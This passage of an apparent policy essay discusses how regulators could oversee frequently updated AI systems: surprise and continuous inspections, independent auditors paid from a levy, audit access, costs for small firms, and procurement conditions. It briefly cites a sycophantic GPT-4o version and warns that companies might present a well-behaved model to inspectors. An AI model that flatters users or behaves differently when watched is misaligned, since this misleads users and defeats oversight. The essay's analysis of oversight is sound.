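Inspections can also miss versions that are in use only briefly. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. An inspector who tested the current model on one random day each quarter would have had roughly a 5% chance of catching it, and about 16% with monthly visits. With Cursor's five-hour update cycle, a quarterly inspector would test about one version in 440. Inspectors therefore need to examine what happened between visits, using update logs, archived checkpoints and complaints. They should also sometimes arrive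 unannounced, because a company that knows the date can prepare a well-behaved version.

Regulators could instead make permission to operate depend on continuous evidence. Gilbert and colleagues see certification for each field of use as the long-term goal of Reward Reports. They hope designers of reinforcement learning systems will become more like civil engineers, whose qualifications public authorities recognise. Under a continuous scheme, the video app's operator could send a regulator the app's main oversight metrics every week, and the app's certificate would lapse if the operator stopped reporting or failed to act on an alarm.

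Continuous reporting would catch problems sooner, but frequent checks produce too many false alarms for the certificate to lapse at every one. The regulator also sees only the measures it asked for, and the company has a strong incentive to make those look good. Inspectors can look for problems nobody thought to measure. Continuous reporting with occasional surprise inspections is worth the expense for software that advises on strokes or runs a power grid, but a film recommender needs much less oversight.

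### Who inspects, and who pays

Outside oversight in the United States will soon get its first large test. In September 2026, several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

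The companies will also hire their own auditors, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative to this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually picked and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could likewise pay for AI audits from a levy on companies.

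Independent auditors can still miss problems if they see too little. To audit a learning system usefully, they need the reward, the update logs, archived checkpoints and results from a holdout group. They also need proof that the model they are examining is the one the public uses. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered this proof. Companies have a fair interest in keeping the reward formula and users' conversations private, but auditors can examine both on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions.

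Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. Few people understand how a large recommender learns, and many of them work, or hope to work, for the companies that build one. A regulator could hire its own engineers, make them wait before joining a company they have inspected, and give university researchers enough access to challenge its findings. Giving researchers access costs the least, and it works even if the regulator has lost interest.

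The cost of inspections would fall hardest on small firms. If a quarterly inspection costs $50,000, a company pays $200,000 a year, which is 20% of revenue for a start-up that earns $1 million and 0.002% for a company that earns $10 billion. Strict rules could leave the market to the companies that worry regulators most. The Digital Services Act avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for very large platforms, but size is a rough guide to danger. A companion chatbot with 200,000 lonely users may do more harm than a shopping site with 50 million customers. A better rule would exempt small firms from fees and paperwork before it exempted them from testing. The British commission's proposed toolkit and shared collection of good practice would similarly help hospitals.

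Governments can also set conditions as customers. They buy a lot of software, and their contracts can require update logs, advance notice of retraining and the right to an earlier version without any new law. They do not yet do this consistently. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) followed a hypothetical AI project through the US Defense Department's rules for buying software. The rules handled cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no guidance on what should trigger retraining or how to manage declining performance.
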